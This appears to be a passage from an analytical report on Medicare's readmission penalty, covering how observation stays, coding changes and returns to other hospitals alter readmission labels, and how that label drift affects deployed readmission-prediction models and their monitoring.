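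The best reason to think the penalty was responsible is that Hsuan and colleagues found no significant decrease among patients who came back between 31 and 45 days after discharge, when a readmission no longer counts toward the penalty. The main result also held when they accounted for observation stays, so hospitals were not simply relabeling the same patients. That result may be an underestimate, because the data include Medicare Advantage patients, who did not count toward the penalty at the time, and the "before" period begins around the time Congress passed the law.

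For complaints where doctors have more discretion, the estimated change in admissions is the same as the overall estimate. It is non-significant only because its confidence interval is wide (−2.1 to 0.4), so the table doesn't really support Hsuan and colleagues' statement that these admissions did not change. The heart failure finding is clearer, but it could be good or bad for patients. A hospital might now arrange a home nurse or an urgent appointment for a patient it would once have admitted. But Hsuan and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Sax and colleagues in which one in three heart failure patients sent home from an emergency department came back, entered a hospital or died within 30 days.

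Hsuan and colleagues cite three studies of total emergency visits, including one by Wadhera and colleagues (BMJ, 2019), that associate the penalty with no change or a slight rise in visits that end with the patient going home. A shift of 0.24 patients per 100 discharges would barely show up in such totals.

MedPAC found that emergency visits after discharge rose about as much for conditions under the penalty (1.9%) as for others (2.1%). It also points out that recently discharged patients made up almost the same share of all emergency visits in 2010 (4.61%) as in 2016 (4.66%). But initial admissions per beneficiary fell by about 17% over those years, so there were fewer recently discharged people to make the visits. Their emergency visits per discharge therefore rose about 22% relative to emergency visits overall, which weakens MedPAC's second argument. Part of that rise is probably because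 the patients whom hospitals still admitted were sicker.

The Center for Medicare Advocacy, a patients' group, objects to another part of MedPAC's reasoning. The group finds it counterintuitive to dismiss a causal link when hospitals with above-average falls in readmissions tended to have increases in observation and emergency use. MedPAC answers that the penalty explains only a small share of those increases.

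Whether or not the penalty increased emergency visits and observation stays, a label that follows the penalty's definition of readmission leaves them out. At a health system in Milwaukee, Pyakuryal and colleagues counted 11,633 returns within 30 days among Medicare patients with the target conditions between 2015 and 2023. Inpatient readmissions made up 72.7% of these returns, emergency visits 19.8% and observation stays 7.5%, so such a label would miss 27% of them. Some of the emergency visits must have been for minor complaints that no hospital would want to predict. The study covers only one health system, and it can't show a trend because it doesn't break the figures down by year.

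### Returns to a different hospital

Hospitals have no reason under the penalty to steer former patients to a competitor, because readmissions to other hospitals still count against them. But some researchers suspected that hospitals were discouraging patients from coming back, because returns to the same hospital were falling while returns to other hospitals were rising.

Islam, Morshed and colleagues (2019), in *Robust policy evaluation from large-scale observational studies*, concluded that the penalty had caused the rise. They later found an error in their calculation, and the journal retracted the paper. Islam and colleagues published a corrected version in June 2026 that reverses the conclusion.

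The corrected version is not strong evidence either. The team paired California readmissions from before October 2012 with similar ones from afterwards. In 12,082 pairs only the earlier patient had gone to a different hospital, and in 9,448 only the later one had. But the data contain 53,353 earlier readmissions and 37,200 later ones, and the method forms as many pairs as it can in which only one patient went elsewhere. If a quarter of patients go elsewhere in both periods, a group of 143 earlier and 100 later readmissions includes about 36 earlier patients and 25 later ones who went elsewhere. The method can then form 36 pairs in which only the earlier patient did so, but only 25 in which only the later one did, although nothing has changed. The published counts imply that the share going elsewhere was at most 25.8% before the penalty and at least 25.4% after it, so it may have fallen slightly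 or clearly risen. The study also lacks a comparison with conditions outside the program. Whether the penalty had any effect here is unknown, though its incentives give little reason to expect one.

In the same data, 26% of the 90,553 readmissions, which include patients of all ages, were to a different hospital. The first hospital's own records would miss these. The share was 32% after a heart attack and 24% after pneumonia, and it was 30% for patients from the lowest-income areas and 22% for those from the highest. One hospital's records therefore understate the risk of readmission more for some groups than for others. Islam and colleagues cite research linking readmission to a different hospital with longer stays and more deaths in the hospital.

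### How extra diagnosis codes lowered the adjusted rate

Most studies of the penalty adjust readmission rates for how sick patients were, and they judge sickness by the diagnosis codes on insurance claims. The calculation is roughly

adjusted rate = (actual readmissions ÷ expected readmissions) × average rate

Suppose 20 of 100 patients are readmitted, the model's expected count is 20, and the average rate is 20%. The adjusted rate is then 20%. If hospitals start recording more diagnoses for the same kind of patient, the expected count might rise to 22. If 20 of 100 patients are still readmitted, the adjusted rate falls to 18.2%, even though patients are no healthier.

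The number of diagnoses listed per admission rose across the country in January 2011. Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (2019), trace the increase to a new electronic format for claims, which had room for 25 diagnoses instead of nine or ten. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, only 15% did, and 70% listed eleven or more.

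Ody and colleagues measured the effect by recalculating the adjusted rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. Their data covered 7 million stays for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia at 3,350 hospitals. The table gives the change in the adjusted readmission rate, in percentage points a year.

| Period | All diagnoses | First nine only |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to March 2010 (before the law) | −0.18 | −0.17 |
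| April 2010 to September 2012 (law passed, no penalties yet) | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| October 2012 to November 2014 (penalties in force) | −0.44 | −0.56 |

With all diagnoses counted, the fall sped up by 1.04 points a year after the law passed. With only nine counted, it sped up by 0.54 points a year, which is 48% less. Over the 30 months before penalties began, that slower rate adds up to an extra fall of 1.35 points that the new format can't explain.

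Ibrahim and colleagues had earlier estimated the share due to coding at 63%, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Hospital readmission reduction*. Their figure is probably higher than Ody and colleagues' because it includes the whole increase in recorded severity, some of which may have been real. Ody and colleagues counted only the part that came from the extra fields.

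Ody and colleagues don't think hospitals were exaggerating how sick their patients were. The jump came within two months, when the format changed, and Medicare's risk scores rely heavily on diagnoses from the year before the stay. To game the scores, a hospital would have had to add codes during earlier care, before it knew which patients would later come in with heart failure.

The coding change also misled researchers more than it reduced penalties. The penalty compares hospitals over the same period, so recording more diagnoses helps a hospital only if it records more than its peers.

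Ody and colleagues then asked whether the penalty caused the remaining 1.35-point fall. Readmissions for target conditions fell by 0.54 points more than for other conditions over the 30 months. But target conditions started with higher rates, and when the team compared percentage changes, the difference shrank to 1.2%, or about 0.25 points, and was no longer significant. Readmissions also fell similarly at small rural hospitals outside the program. They conclude that the penalty either had no effect or lowered readmissions for all conditions at all hospitals by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

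This weakens the suggestion by Hsuan and colleagues that emergency departments may account for about half of the penalty's effect. They base that estimate on comparing their 1.4% decrease with a 2.5% decrease from Ody and colleagues. The 2.5% appears to be the 0.54-point difference as a share of the original rate of about 20.5%, a comparison that Ody and colleagues consider misleading.

Later coding changes have had different effects. In 2016, new instructions required hospitals to record COPD as the main diagnosis for patients who had both a flare-up of COPD and a lung infection. In an update to its 2018 report, MedPAC found that COPD admissions rose by 71,000 the next year and pneumonia admissions fell by 50,000. Recorded death rates rose for both conditions, probably because the reclassified patients were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients but more likely to die than other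 COPD patients. The death rate for the two conditions combined fell slightly, from 14.0% to 13.9%. The authorities revised the instructions again at the end of 2017.

### Evidence of better care

Raw readmission rates, which don't depend on how many diagnoses a hospital records, also fell between 2010 and 2016. MedPAC found drops of 3.0 percentage points for heart attack, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with an average of 0.7 for conditions outside the program. Moving patients into observation explains part of this, but probably not all of it.

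MedPAC first reported that the raw readmission rate for all conditions fell from 16.7% to 15.0%, then found it had left out readmissions after the end of fiscal 2016. The corrected 2016 rate was 15.6%, so about a third of the reported fall was an error. Developers of readmission predictors can make the same mistake if their data end too soon, because patients discharged in the last month are labeled as not readmitted before their 30 days are up.

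Raw readmission rates have been roughly flat since 2014, while adjusted rates kept falling. MedPAC attributes some of the gap to coding but argues that patients were also getting sicker, which would mean that the flat raw rate hides some improvement. Its evidence doesn't depend on diagnosis codes. Between 2010 and 2017, admissions for heart failure fell from 18.0 to 16.4 per 1,000 beneficiaries, probably because doctors treated more of the milder cases outside the hospital. The share of heart failure patients who went home without home health care fell from 49.1% to 45.1%, while more received home health care or went to nursing facilities or hospices. These changes are reasonable evidence that patients were sicker, though the shift in discharges could also mean that hospitals were arranging more care for similar patients, which the penalty was meant to encourage.

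Atul Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals with stronger and weaker financial incentives under the penalty, which avoids having to find conditions that the penalty could not have affected. In this analysis, hospitals' responses to the penalty account for two-thirds of the decrease in readmissions. About half of the decrease came from better care and the rest from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. If those halves refer to the part that the penalty caused, about a third of the total decrease came from better care, a third from selective admission, and a third from other causes.

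These fractions are rough. Hospitals with the most to lose from the penalty generally have high readmission rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average even without a penalty, so the result depends on how well Gupta separated the penalty's effect from that drift. The split is still plausible, and it is consistent with both the selective admission that Hsuan and colleagues found in emergency departments and the changes that hospitals describe. In a survey that MedPAC cites, most hospital administrators said the penalty had a "great impact" on their efforts to reduce readmissions.

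Gupta, David and Kim, in *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, studied a large home health care company that worked with many hospitals. The company provided more care to heart disease patients who came from hospitals at greater risk of a penalty, particularly hospitals that sent it many patients, but the extra care does not appear to have reduced their readmissions.

Other policies besides the penalty also influenced hospitals. CMS began publishing hospitals' readmission rates in 2009, and Congress funded separate programs to improve patients' transition from hospital to home. Readmissions fell among privately insured patients too. MedPAC notes that something else may have been reducing readmissions, or that hospitals may have improved care for everyone once they had a reason to improve it for some patients.

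### The dispute over deaths after discharge

If hospitals turned away patients who needed to come back, some of those patients may have died. Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018), led by a different Gupta, raised this concern in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*. They studied 115,245 Medicare patients with heart failure at 416 hospitals in a national registry. From the years before the law to the penalty period, the adjusted 30-day readmission rate fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while the adjusted 30-day death rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. Deaths within a year rose from 31.3% to 36.3%.

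National data show a similar rise. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, examined all traditional Medicare patients with heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia from 2006 to 2014. The unadjusted death rate in the 30 days after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2% for heart failure and from 7.6% to 8.6% for pneumonia. The dispute is about whether the penalty contributed to these increases.

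Khera and colleagues think the penalty program did not increase deaths, because deaths after heart failure began rising in 2007, three years before the law. Given that earlier rise, the death rate would have been higher after the law even if the law had no effect, so they tested whether the monthly trend became steeper when Congress passed the law or when penalties began. They found no significant change for any of the three conditions. They also doubt that the registry represents the country, since hospitals join it voluntarily.

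Three months later, Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) studied much the same population and reached a different conclusion in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. They divided 8.3 million stays between 2005 and 2015 into four 30-month periods, two before the law and two after. They compared each later increase in deaths after discharge with the increase between the first two periods. The table gives the increases in percentage points.

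| Condition | Between the two periods before the law | After the law passed | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |

For both conditions, deaths rose significantly faster after the law passed than before, while deaths after heart attacks fell. If the penalty caused all of the extra increase in the last column, it would account for roughly 5,000 deaths in two and a half years. Wadhera and colleagues do not claim that it did, but The Hospitalist's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program may be doing more harm than good* quotes them calling a causal link the "most concerning" possibility.

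For heart failure, the two national studies' estimates are closer than their conclusions. Khera and colleagues estimate that the trend in the death rate steepened by 0.006 points a month when the law passed, with a confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.015. Over 30 months, that would raise the average death rate by 0.09 points, with a range of about −0.03 to 0.23. Wadhera and colleagues' estimate for the same period is 0.22 points, just inside that range. Their estimate was statistically significant, whereas Khera and colleagues could not rule out zero and reported no evidence of harm.

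Studies disagree about how pneumonia deaths changed after the law. Khera and colleagues found that the death rate was already rising by 0.005 points a month before the law, or 0.15 points over 30 months, and that the rise paused after the law passed. Wadhera and colleagues found almost no rise before the law, so the later increase looks like a change from the earlier trend. The result depends largely on how each team adjusted the earlier years for patients' health.

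Recording extra diagnoses raises the expected number of deaths, just as it raises the expected number of readmissions, so risk adjustment could hide a real increase in deaths after 2011. This may be part of the reason MedPAC found heart failure deaths rising in the raw data but falling after adjustment. Khera and colleagues reply that their unadjusted and adjusted trends look similar, which makes this less of a concern for their own result.

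Two further findings count against the idea that the penalty caused deaths. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase linked to the start of penalties when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of 30 days after discharge. If hospitals discharge dying patients sooner, for example to a hospice, some deaths occur in the month after the stay instead of during it, without any more people dying. The in-hospital death rate for heart failure did fall, from 4.3% to 3.5% between 2006 and 2014. But this can explain only part of the rise in deaths after discharge, because Khera and colleagues' raw rate for deaths during the stay or the 30 days after it still rose, from 12.7% to 13.6%.

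MedPAC also found that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions tended to have slightly larger falls in deaths. That pattern would be unlikely if hospitals were avoiding readmissions by neglecting patients, but it does not rule out harm at hospitals that tried to cut readmissions and failed. In its update, MedPAC reported that raw heart failure mortality rose slightly through 2015 but was back at its 2011 level by 2017.

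The evidence on deaths is least worrying for heart attacks. Atul Gupta's comparison of hospitals found that the penalty reduced deaths after heart attacks. In *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (2019), Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues compared death rates at 3,263 hospitals with the rates expected from earlier trends. After heart attacks, the death rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than expected for Black patients, though the confidence interval nearly reaches zero, and about as expected for white patients.

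The penalty probably did not cause a large increase in deaths, but these studies cannot exclude a small one for heart failure or pneumonia. In Wadhera and colleagues' results, the extra deaths were mainly among patients who had not been readmitted. This is the most important detail for a readmission predictor, because those patients are labeled 0 (not readmitted), whatever caused their deaths.

### Labels, inputs and health

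The table sorts these changes by how they affect a model that uses Medicare's definition of a readmission. It compares each change with what would have happened to a similar patient before.

| Change | Label | Inputs | Patient's health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors send home a returning patient they would once have admitted | 0 instead of 1 | Fewer past admissions at the next stay | Depends on the care at home |
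| The patient returns to a different hospital | 0 in one hospital's records, 1 in CMS's | The discharging hospital may not see the other stay | Possibly worse |
| Claims have room for more diagnoses | Same | The patient looks sicker | Same |
| New instructions change the main diagnosis | Usually the same | A different condition | Same |
| Better care prevents a return | 0 instead of 1 | May include more follow-up appointments | Better |
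| The patient dies at home without returning | 0 | Same | Worst possible outcome |
| Doctors treat a mild case without a first admission | None, because the patient is not in the data | The remaining patients are sicker | Depends on the care |

A new main diagnosis can occasionally change the label too, because the penalty's measures and CMS's rule for planned readmissions both depend on diagnosis codes. For example, CMS more than doubled the number of pneumonia cases the penalty covers when it widened the pneumonia measure.

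Better care and stricter criteria for admission from the emergency department have the same effect on the label, and the records a model usually learns from do not distinguish them. If a hospital's counted readmissions fall from 20% to 18%, its staff may have kept two more patients in every hundred well, or sent two more home from the emergency department. To find out which, the hospital would need to look at emergency visits, observation stays and deaths among patients with no counted readmission.

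## What happens to a deployed model when the meaning of its label changes?

A hospital can use the same readmission predictor for years while changing which returning patients it admits. If it keeps more of them under observation instead of admitting them, fewer returns are labeled 1, and a patient with a 30% chance of a counted readmission is more likely to return than a patient with that same chance used to be. This is proxy-target drift, a change over time in how the label relates to what the hospital wants to know, caused by changes in how staff handle or record events.

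In the earlier formula, score = r × a × u, r is the chance of an acute return, a is the chance of admission on return, and u is the chance that the return counts as unplanned. Proxy-target drift is a change in a or u while r stays the same.

### Changes in the patients, their risk and the records

Two other changes can be mistaken for a change in the label's meaning. The hospital may start treating a different mix of patients, or patients of the same kind may become more or less likely to return.

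A change in patient mix is fairly easy to identify. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe one that affected a model for predicting suicidal behavior at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In February 2021, the number of patients that staff would have to screen to find one true case rose from a monthly median of 19 to 136. Vanderbilt had begun applying the model to a much broader population, and the number was still 22 among the kind of patients it originally covered.

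Splitting patients into groups does not distinguish a change in risk from a change in recording. Suppose patients like B, from the earlier example, have a 40% chance of an acute return, the hospital admits 90% of those who return, and no return looks planned. The table shows what the hospital would record for these patients after various changes.

| What changes | Counted readmissions | All acute returns | Share of returns admitted |
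|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 40% | 90% |
| The hospital treats fewer patients like B | 36% | 40% | 90% |
| Better care prevents a third of their returns | 24% | 27% | 90% |
| The hospital keeps more of them under observation | 24% | 40% | 60% |
| They get sicker, and the hospital keeps more of them under observation | 36% | 60% | 60% |

A model trained on counted readmissions learns only from the first column of figures. That column doesn't distinguish better care from greater use of observation, and it can completely omit a 50% rise in acute returns.

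The usual vocabulary of machine learning also doesn't separate better care from more observation, because both count as concept shift. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, define concept shift as a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome, and covariate shift as a change in the inputs alone. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) has a closer term, "definition-level shifts", for changes in what the data mean. Its example is sepsis, where new clinical criteria replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure and so changed which patients had the diagnosis. The term fits readmissions imperfectly, because hospitals changed which returns were inpatient, while Medicare's rule that only inpatient returns count has stayed the same since 2012.

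### Retraining on the new label

Suppose a hospital trains a model while it admits 90% of all returning patients. Patient A has a 30% chance of returning, so A scores 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. Patient B has a 40% chance and scores 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The hospital then starts keeping many returning patients like B under observation instead of admitting them, so it admits only 60% of them. B's health is the same, but B's chance of a counted readmission is now 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24.

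The hospital can keep the original model, which still ranks B first, or retrain it on the new records, which makes it rank A first. If there are equal numbers of the two kinds of patient, the usual measures are as follows.

| Model | Counted readmissions ÷ predicted | AUC for counted readmissions | AUC for all acute returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the change | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Original, after the change | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
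| Retrained, after the change | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

By the hospital's own measures, the original model has broken down: it predicts too many readmissions and ranks patients worse than chance. Retraining appears to fix both faults. But the original model is still as good as it ever was at picking out the patients who come back, and the retrained one is worse than guessing. (The AUCs are all low because the example has only two kinds of patient, with similar risks.)

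The reversal would be delayed if the hospital retrained on several years of records. B would fall below A when the average share admitted dropped below 67.5%, which would happen once more than three-quarters of the training data came from after the change.

An intercept correction would avoid this because it shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount, which corrects the predicted total without changing the ranking. A hospital that only wants the totals to match therefore has a reason to prefer it to full retraining. But the hospital would still be lowering its estimates for patients who are as likely to return as before, and if it kept a fixed cutoff for extra help, fewer of them would qualify.

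### What Duke's quarterly checks could detect

Duke watched its readmission model more closely than most. A group of doctors, case managers, statisticians and others met every quarter to review the readmission rate, the spread of scores, the AUC and the calibration. Gallagher and colleagues found no other published report of a similar model's AUC over time.

In 2018 and 2019, readmission rates at the three hospitals were stable, and the AUC varied by less than 7%. The calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread out as widely as the actual ones, was between 0.97 and 1.07. The cutoffs Duke had set from early 2018 scores, 14 for yellow and 21 for red, still divided patients in about the same proportions.

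The check on the cutoffs could not have revealed a change in how Duke billed returns. The software calculates scores from the inputs alone, so the distribution of scores would shift only later, as patients' histories came to include fewer inpatient stays. The check is better at catching changes in diagnosis coding, which can raise scores directly.

AUC and calibration depend on the label, but Duke always used the same label, which counted inpatient returns to its own hospitals. If that label already missed many patients when the monitoring began, it could miss them every quarter and still produce a steady AUC. Most of the documented growth in observation stays came before 2018. A hospital that moved the same proportion of every kind of return into observation would also see little change in AUC or calibration, though its readmission rate would fall.

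Duke's flat readmission rate is some evidence that no large shift of this kind happened in those two years, unless a rise in acute returns offset it. A shift of the size seen nationally would have been hard to notice. As calculated earlier from the target-condition figures of Sabbatini and colleagues, the share of returns billed as inpatient care fell from about 94% to 91%. That drop would lower a 12% readmission rate to 11.6% over several years, while Duke's quarterly rate would vary by about 0.3 points through chance alone. An average shift this small would also do little harm to a ranking, unless the shift was much larger for particular complaints or hospitals.

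### Readmission models over longer periods

Vanderbilt tracked the monthly ratio of actual to predicted readmissions for LACE+, a deployed readmission model, from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio showed no significant trend for two and a half years, then possibly began to fall. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that the hospital may have been preventing more readmissions or that the model's calibration may have been getting worse. More observation stays would produce the same pattern, as would more returns to other hospitals, which Vanderbilt's records don't include. COVID-19 also disrupted hospital care during the later part of the period.

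In a larger study, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used surgical records from Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, which are outside the penalty. They trained models on operations from 2013 and tested them on 1.57 million later operations, through 2023. The recorded readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, while the rates of death and pneumonia changed less. The readmission model drifted the most. An automatic procedure recalibrated it six times, compared with four for the pneumonia model and two for the mortality model.

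Recalibration restored the readmission model's accuracy but lowered its sensitivity, the share of readmitted patients it flagged, below its starting level. Whether that was a loss depends on why readmissions had fallen. If surgical care had improved, fewer patients needed flagging, but if hospitals were treating more returning patients as outpatients, the update made the model less likely to flag people who were still coming back. The study did not test which explanation was true, and nobody had deployed these models.

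No published study appears to measure a deployed readmission predictor before and after a known change in observation practice or coding. The change in the records is documented, and a model retrained on those records will reproduce it because of how models learn. Any estimate of how much this has altered scores in an actual hospital is an inference.

### Checks that separate billing from health

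Statistical drift alarms would not show whether the label's meaning or patients' outcomes had changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes formal tests for changes in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and treats the labels as ground truth that is expensive to collect. Readmission labels, by contrast, arrive automatically after 30 days but may not be ground truth. In the example, patients like B go from 57% of counted readmissions to 47%. With enough data, such a test could detect that change, but it would also detect the same change if better care had kept those patients at home.

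*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) acknowledges that standard methods can't tell a real change in disease from a change in coding practice. It proposes checking which codes change together, because a real change tends to affect clinically related codes, while an administrative one tends to affect codes in the same billing category. A sudden fall in short readmissions across unrelated complaints would therefore suggest a change in billing. This check is less useful when a hospital changes how it handles one complaint, such as chest pain, because the affected codes are then related clinically and also share a billing category.

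A more direct check is to keep a second label that counts all acute returns, including observation stays. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, a 2023 paper, used a similar remedy for a blood test of kidney function. Laboratories had switched to a new formula and recorded the result under a different code. A model trained on 2017 data could correctly predict poor kidney function in 2018 and still be marked wrong because the result was under the new code. Counting either code as the outcome fixed this, and the frequency of the combined outcome stayed at about 2.5% to 3.1%. At Kaiser, as described earlier, the inpatient and combined labels moved in opposite directions.

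The second check is the share of returning patients whom the hospital admits, calculated separately for each complaint, age group, insurer and hospital. It estimates a directly but requires many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, a hospital needs about 200 returns in the group before the change and 200 after. For a fall from 94% to 91%, it needs about 1,200 in each period. Duke could reach that number across all its patients, but a small hospital could not reach it for heart failure alone.

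Neither check shows whether the returning patients are equally sick from year to year. If emergency doctors start observing patients they would once have sent home, the number of acute returns rises and the share admitted falls, even though the patients who would have been admitted before still are. Ruling this out requires reading patients' charts. Reviewers could take a sample of observation returns from each year and, without seeing the dates, judge by a single standard which patients needed inpatient care.

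### When the help changes the outcome

Even if hospitals never changed their billing, using a readmission score would change the data. Fybish and Susnjak review research on this problem, called performative prediction, in which a model's predictions influence the outcomes it predicts. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on a fixed set of past data. The performative version is

performative risk of θ = average loss of model θ on the data that arise when people use model θ

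where θ stands for the model's weights. Readmission is one of the review's two running examples, because a high score leads staff to help the patient, and the help can prevent the readmission. The review separates such internal shifts from external ones, which would happen without the model. A move toward observation in response to audits or penalties is external.

An internal shift can make a model's scores alternately fall and rise with each retraining. Suppose patients like B score 0.36, the cutoff for a nurse's visits is 0.30, and the visits prevent a third of returns. Their counted readmission rate falls to 24%. A model retrained on those records scores them 0.24, so they lose the visits, their rate goes back to 36%, and the next retraining puts them above the cutoff again. Davis, Walsh and Matheny warn that updating on such data can remove useful signals from a model.

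A good model also looks worse when the hospital effectively helps the patients it flags as high-risk. If equal numbers of patients have a 40% and a 10% chance of readmission, a model that ranks them correctly has an AUC of 0.70. If staff act on those correct predictions and halve the first group's risk, the AUC drops to 0.60.

Duke's figures therefore describe risk under the care that patients received. At its two larger hospitals, 46% and 47% of patients got help before discharge, such as transportation or home health visits, compared with 26% at the third. Those who got help had higher scores on average. The score may not have prompted the help, since a frail patient who needs a nursing home would score high anyway. The calibration slopes near 1 suggest either that the help prevented few readmissions or that the hospitals in Epic's training data were giving similar help.

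A randomized trial can remove this distortion. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) uses a trial at Michigan Medicine that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive check-in calls or not. The hospital was already using LACE and wanted to know whether Epic's model predicted readmission better. Comparing the models only on patients who weren't called gives an unbiased answer but discards more than half of the data. The paper shows that averaging the two groups' AUCs can favor the wrong model, because a model's measured AUC falls if it gives its highest scores to the people whom the calls help most.

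The study reweights the patients who got calls so that they resemble the patients who would and would not have been readmitted without calls. With this method, a sample of 200 patients was enough for about an 80% chance of detecting Epic's modest advantage, while using the uncalled group alone required more than 1,000. The outcome was still limited to unplanned readmissions to Michigan Medicine. Randomizing the calls removes their effect on the comparison, but patients in both groups return to the same hospital, whose habits in choosing between admission and observation still affect the outcome.

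### When discharge decisions determine the data

A hospital sees how a patient does only after the length of stay it chose. If it always sends a certain kind of patient home on day 3, it has no record of how those patients would have done if they had gone home on day 5. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (Liu, Schechtman and colleagues, 2026) studies how these missing outcomes affect a model that the hospital keeps retraining.

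In their model of a hospital, patients of several types arrive each day, and each type has its own curve relating readmission risk to length of stay. An example is

log-odds of readmission = b₀ + b₁ × days in hospital

with b₁ below zero, so that longer stays reduce the risk. The hospital doesn't know the true curves. It estimates them from past discharges, uses the estimates to decide whom to discharge, and periodically retrains on the results. It pays a cost for readmissions and another for crowding.

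Liu and colleagues compare two kinds of discharge rule. Under a threshold rule, the hospital discharges patients whose predicted risk is low enough. Under a "discharge-up-to" rule, the hospital sets a target number of inpatients and discharges patients until it reaches that target, starting with those who would gain least from staying longer.

The first proof shows that a biased model can perpetuate its own bias. If exactly the same number of patients of each type arrives every day, the model can lead the hospital to always discharge one type early. The hospital then never collects data on longer stays for those patients, so retraining cannot correct the bias, even if they would have benefited from staying.

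Irregular arrivals give the hospital the variety in lengths of stay that it needs for retraining, without experimenting on patients. The discharge-up-to rule sends some patients home sooner than usual on crowded days and lets others stay on quiet days. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every type of patient then has some chance of every length of stay up to the maximum. The conditions include some chance of any number of arrivals on a given day, and a rule that newly arrived patients of some type are among the last in line for discharge. If the hospital has also chosen the right mathematical form for the risk curves, retraining eventually recovers the true curves from any starting point.

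The team tested this in simulations based on 17,947 patients at an Indiana hospital between 2010 and 2017, starting from a model that underestimated risk for Black patients. According to the paper's summary, after 50 rounds of retraining the error in estimated risk was 24% to 25% lower than with the best threshold rules. The reduction is 22% to 23% if calculated from the errors listed in the paper (0.095, compared with 0.121 and 0.123 for the threshold rules), and another passage gives it as 32%. The error fell for both Black and white patients, but the gap between them did not shrink.

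However, the method assumes that recorded readmissions are correct, so better discharge rules can fill in missing outcomes but can't correct recorded ones. The "true" risk in the simulations comes from a model fitted to the hospital's readmission records, and the proofs assume that the risk curves stay fixed. If the hospital admits 60% of returning patients like B, retraining on outcomes from every length of stay gives an accurate estimate of the chance of a recorded readmission, 0.24, but the chance of an acute return is 0.40. The Indiana records also span the start of the penalty and years in which observation stays were growing nationally, so the fitted curves may average over more than one billing practice.

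### Software that helps set the label

Hospitals now also use software to decide whether a stay should be inpatient or observation. For a returning patient, that decision determines the label.

Some of this software follows simple rules. *Quality improvement project to reduce medicare 1-day write-offs* describes an alert in Epic's record system, which also runs Duke's readmission score. The alert appears when a doctor orders the discharge of a traditional Medicare inpatient who has stayed less than two midnights. A review team then checks whether the stay meets Medicare's criteria for inpatient care. If the team and the doctor agree that it doesn't, they cancel the inpatient order and change the stay to observation. If the patient had gone home from an earlier admission two weeks before, this would change that admission's readmission label from 1 to 0 shortly before the patient left.

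Commercial AI tools seem mainly to push the other way, toward fewer observation stays. Hospitals have a financial motive for this, since inpatient stays pay more. Xsolis, which sells such a tool, reports in *Peer-Reviewed Proof* that Yale New Haven Health's monthly observation rate fell from 16.69% to 12.75% after it adopted the company's score. AONL's *Doylestown Health uses technology to improve observation rates* reports that a Pennsylvania hospital, by its own account, "improved" its observation rate by 20% in six months with an AI severity score. Both are before-and-after figures from interested parties, and they cover all stays, not only returns.

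If Yale's change applied equally to returning patients, about 24% of those previously placed under observation would be admitted as inpatients instead. At a hospital that had been admitting 82% of returning patients, that share would rise to about 86%, and counted readmissions would increase by about 5% with no change in patients' health. A readmission predictor trained on the earlier records would appear to underestimate risk.

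According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Peer reviewed evidence that AI is reshaping concurrent authorization*, a study at Baylor found that 86% of the patients for whom a tool indicated inpatient care were inpatients when they left. If staff see the tool's advice before they decide a patient's status, some of that agreement comes from following the advice, which makes the hospital's decisions a weaker check on the tool. A readmission predictor trained at the same hospital would then partly learn to predict the other tool's advice.

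Stanford HAI's *Toward responsible AI in health insurance decision making* describes how insurers are also adopting AI to review care, and they usually gain from the cheaper status. Diagnosis coding may be changing for similar reasons. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, analyzed hospitals that had disclosed using AI. The association found that recorded cases of anemia from acute blood loss rose sharply, though many of the patients never had a transfusion. The lack of transfusions is weak evidence of false coding, because a mild case may not need one. But a readmission predictor that counts diagnoses would give these patients higher scores whether or not the codes were justified.

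### Two rule changes as tests

Medicare's latest changes to the penalty, which add Medicare Advantage patients and sepsis patients, offer a chance to measure proxy-target drift directly. Neither changes the definition of the label in a hospital model that already covers every insurer and condition. A patient from either group who returns under observation is labeled 0 both before and after the penalty includes that group. If the labels change in response to the new rules, it will be because hospitals have changed what they do.

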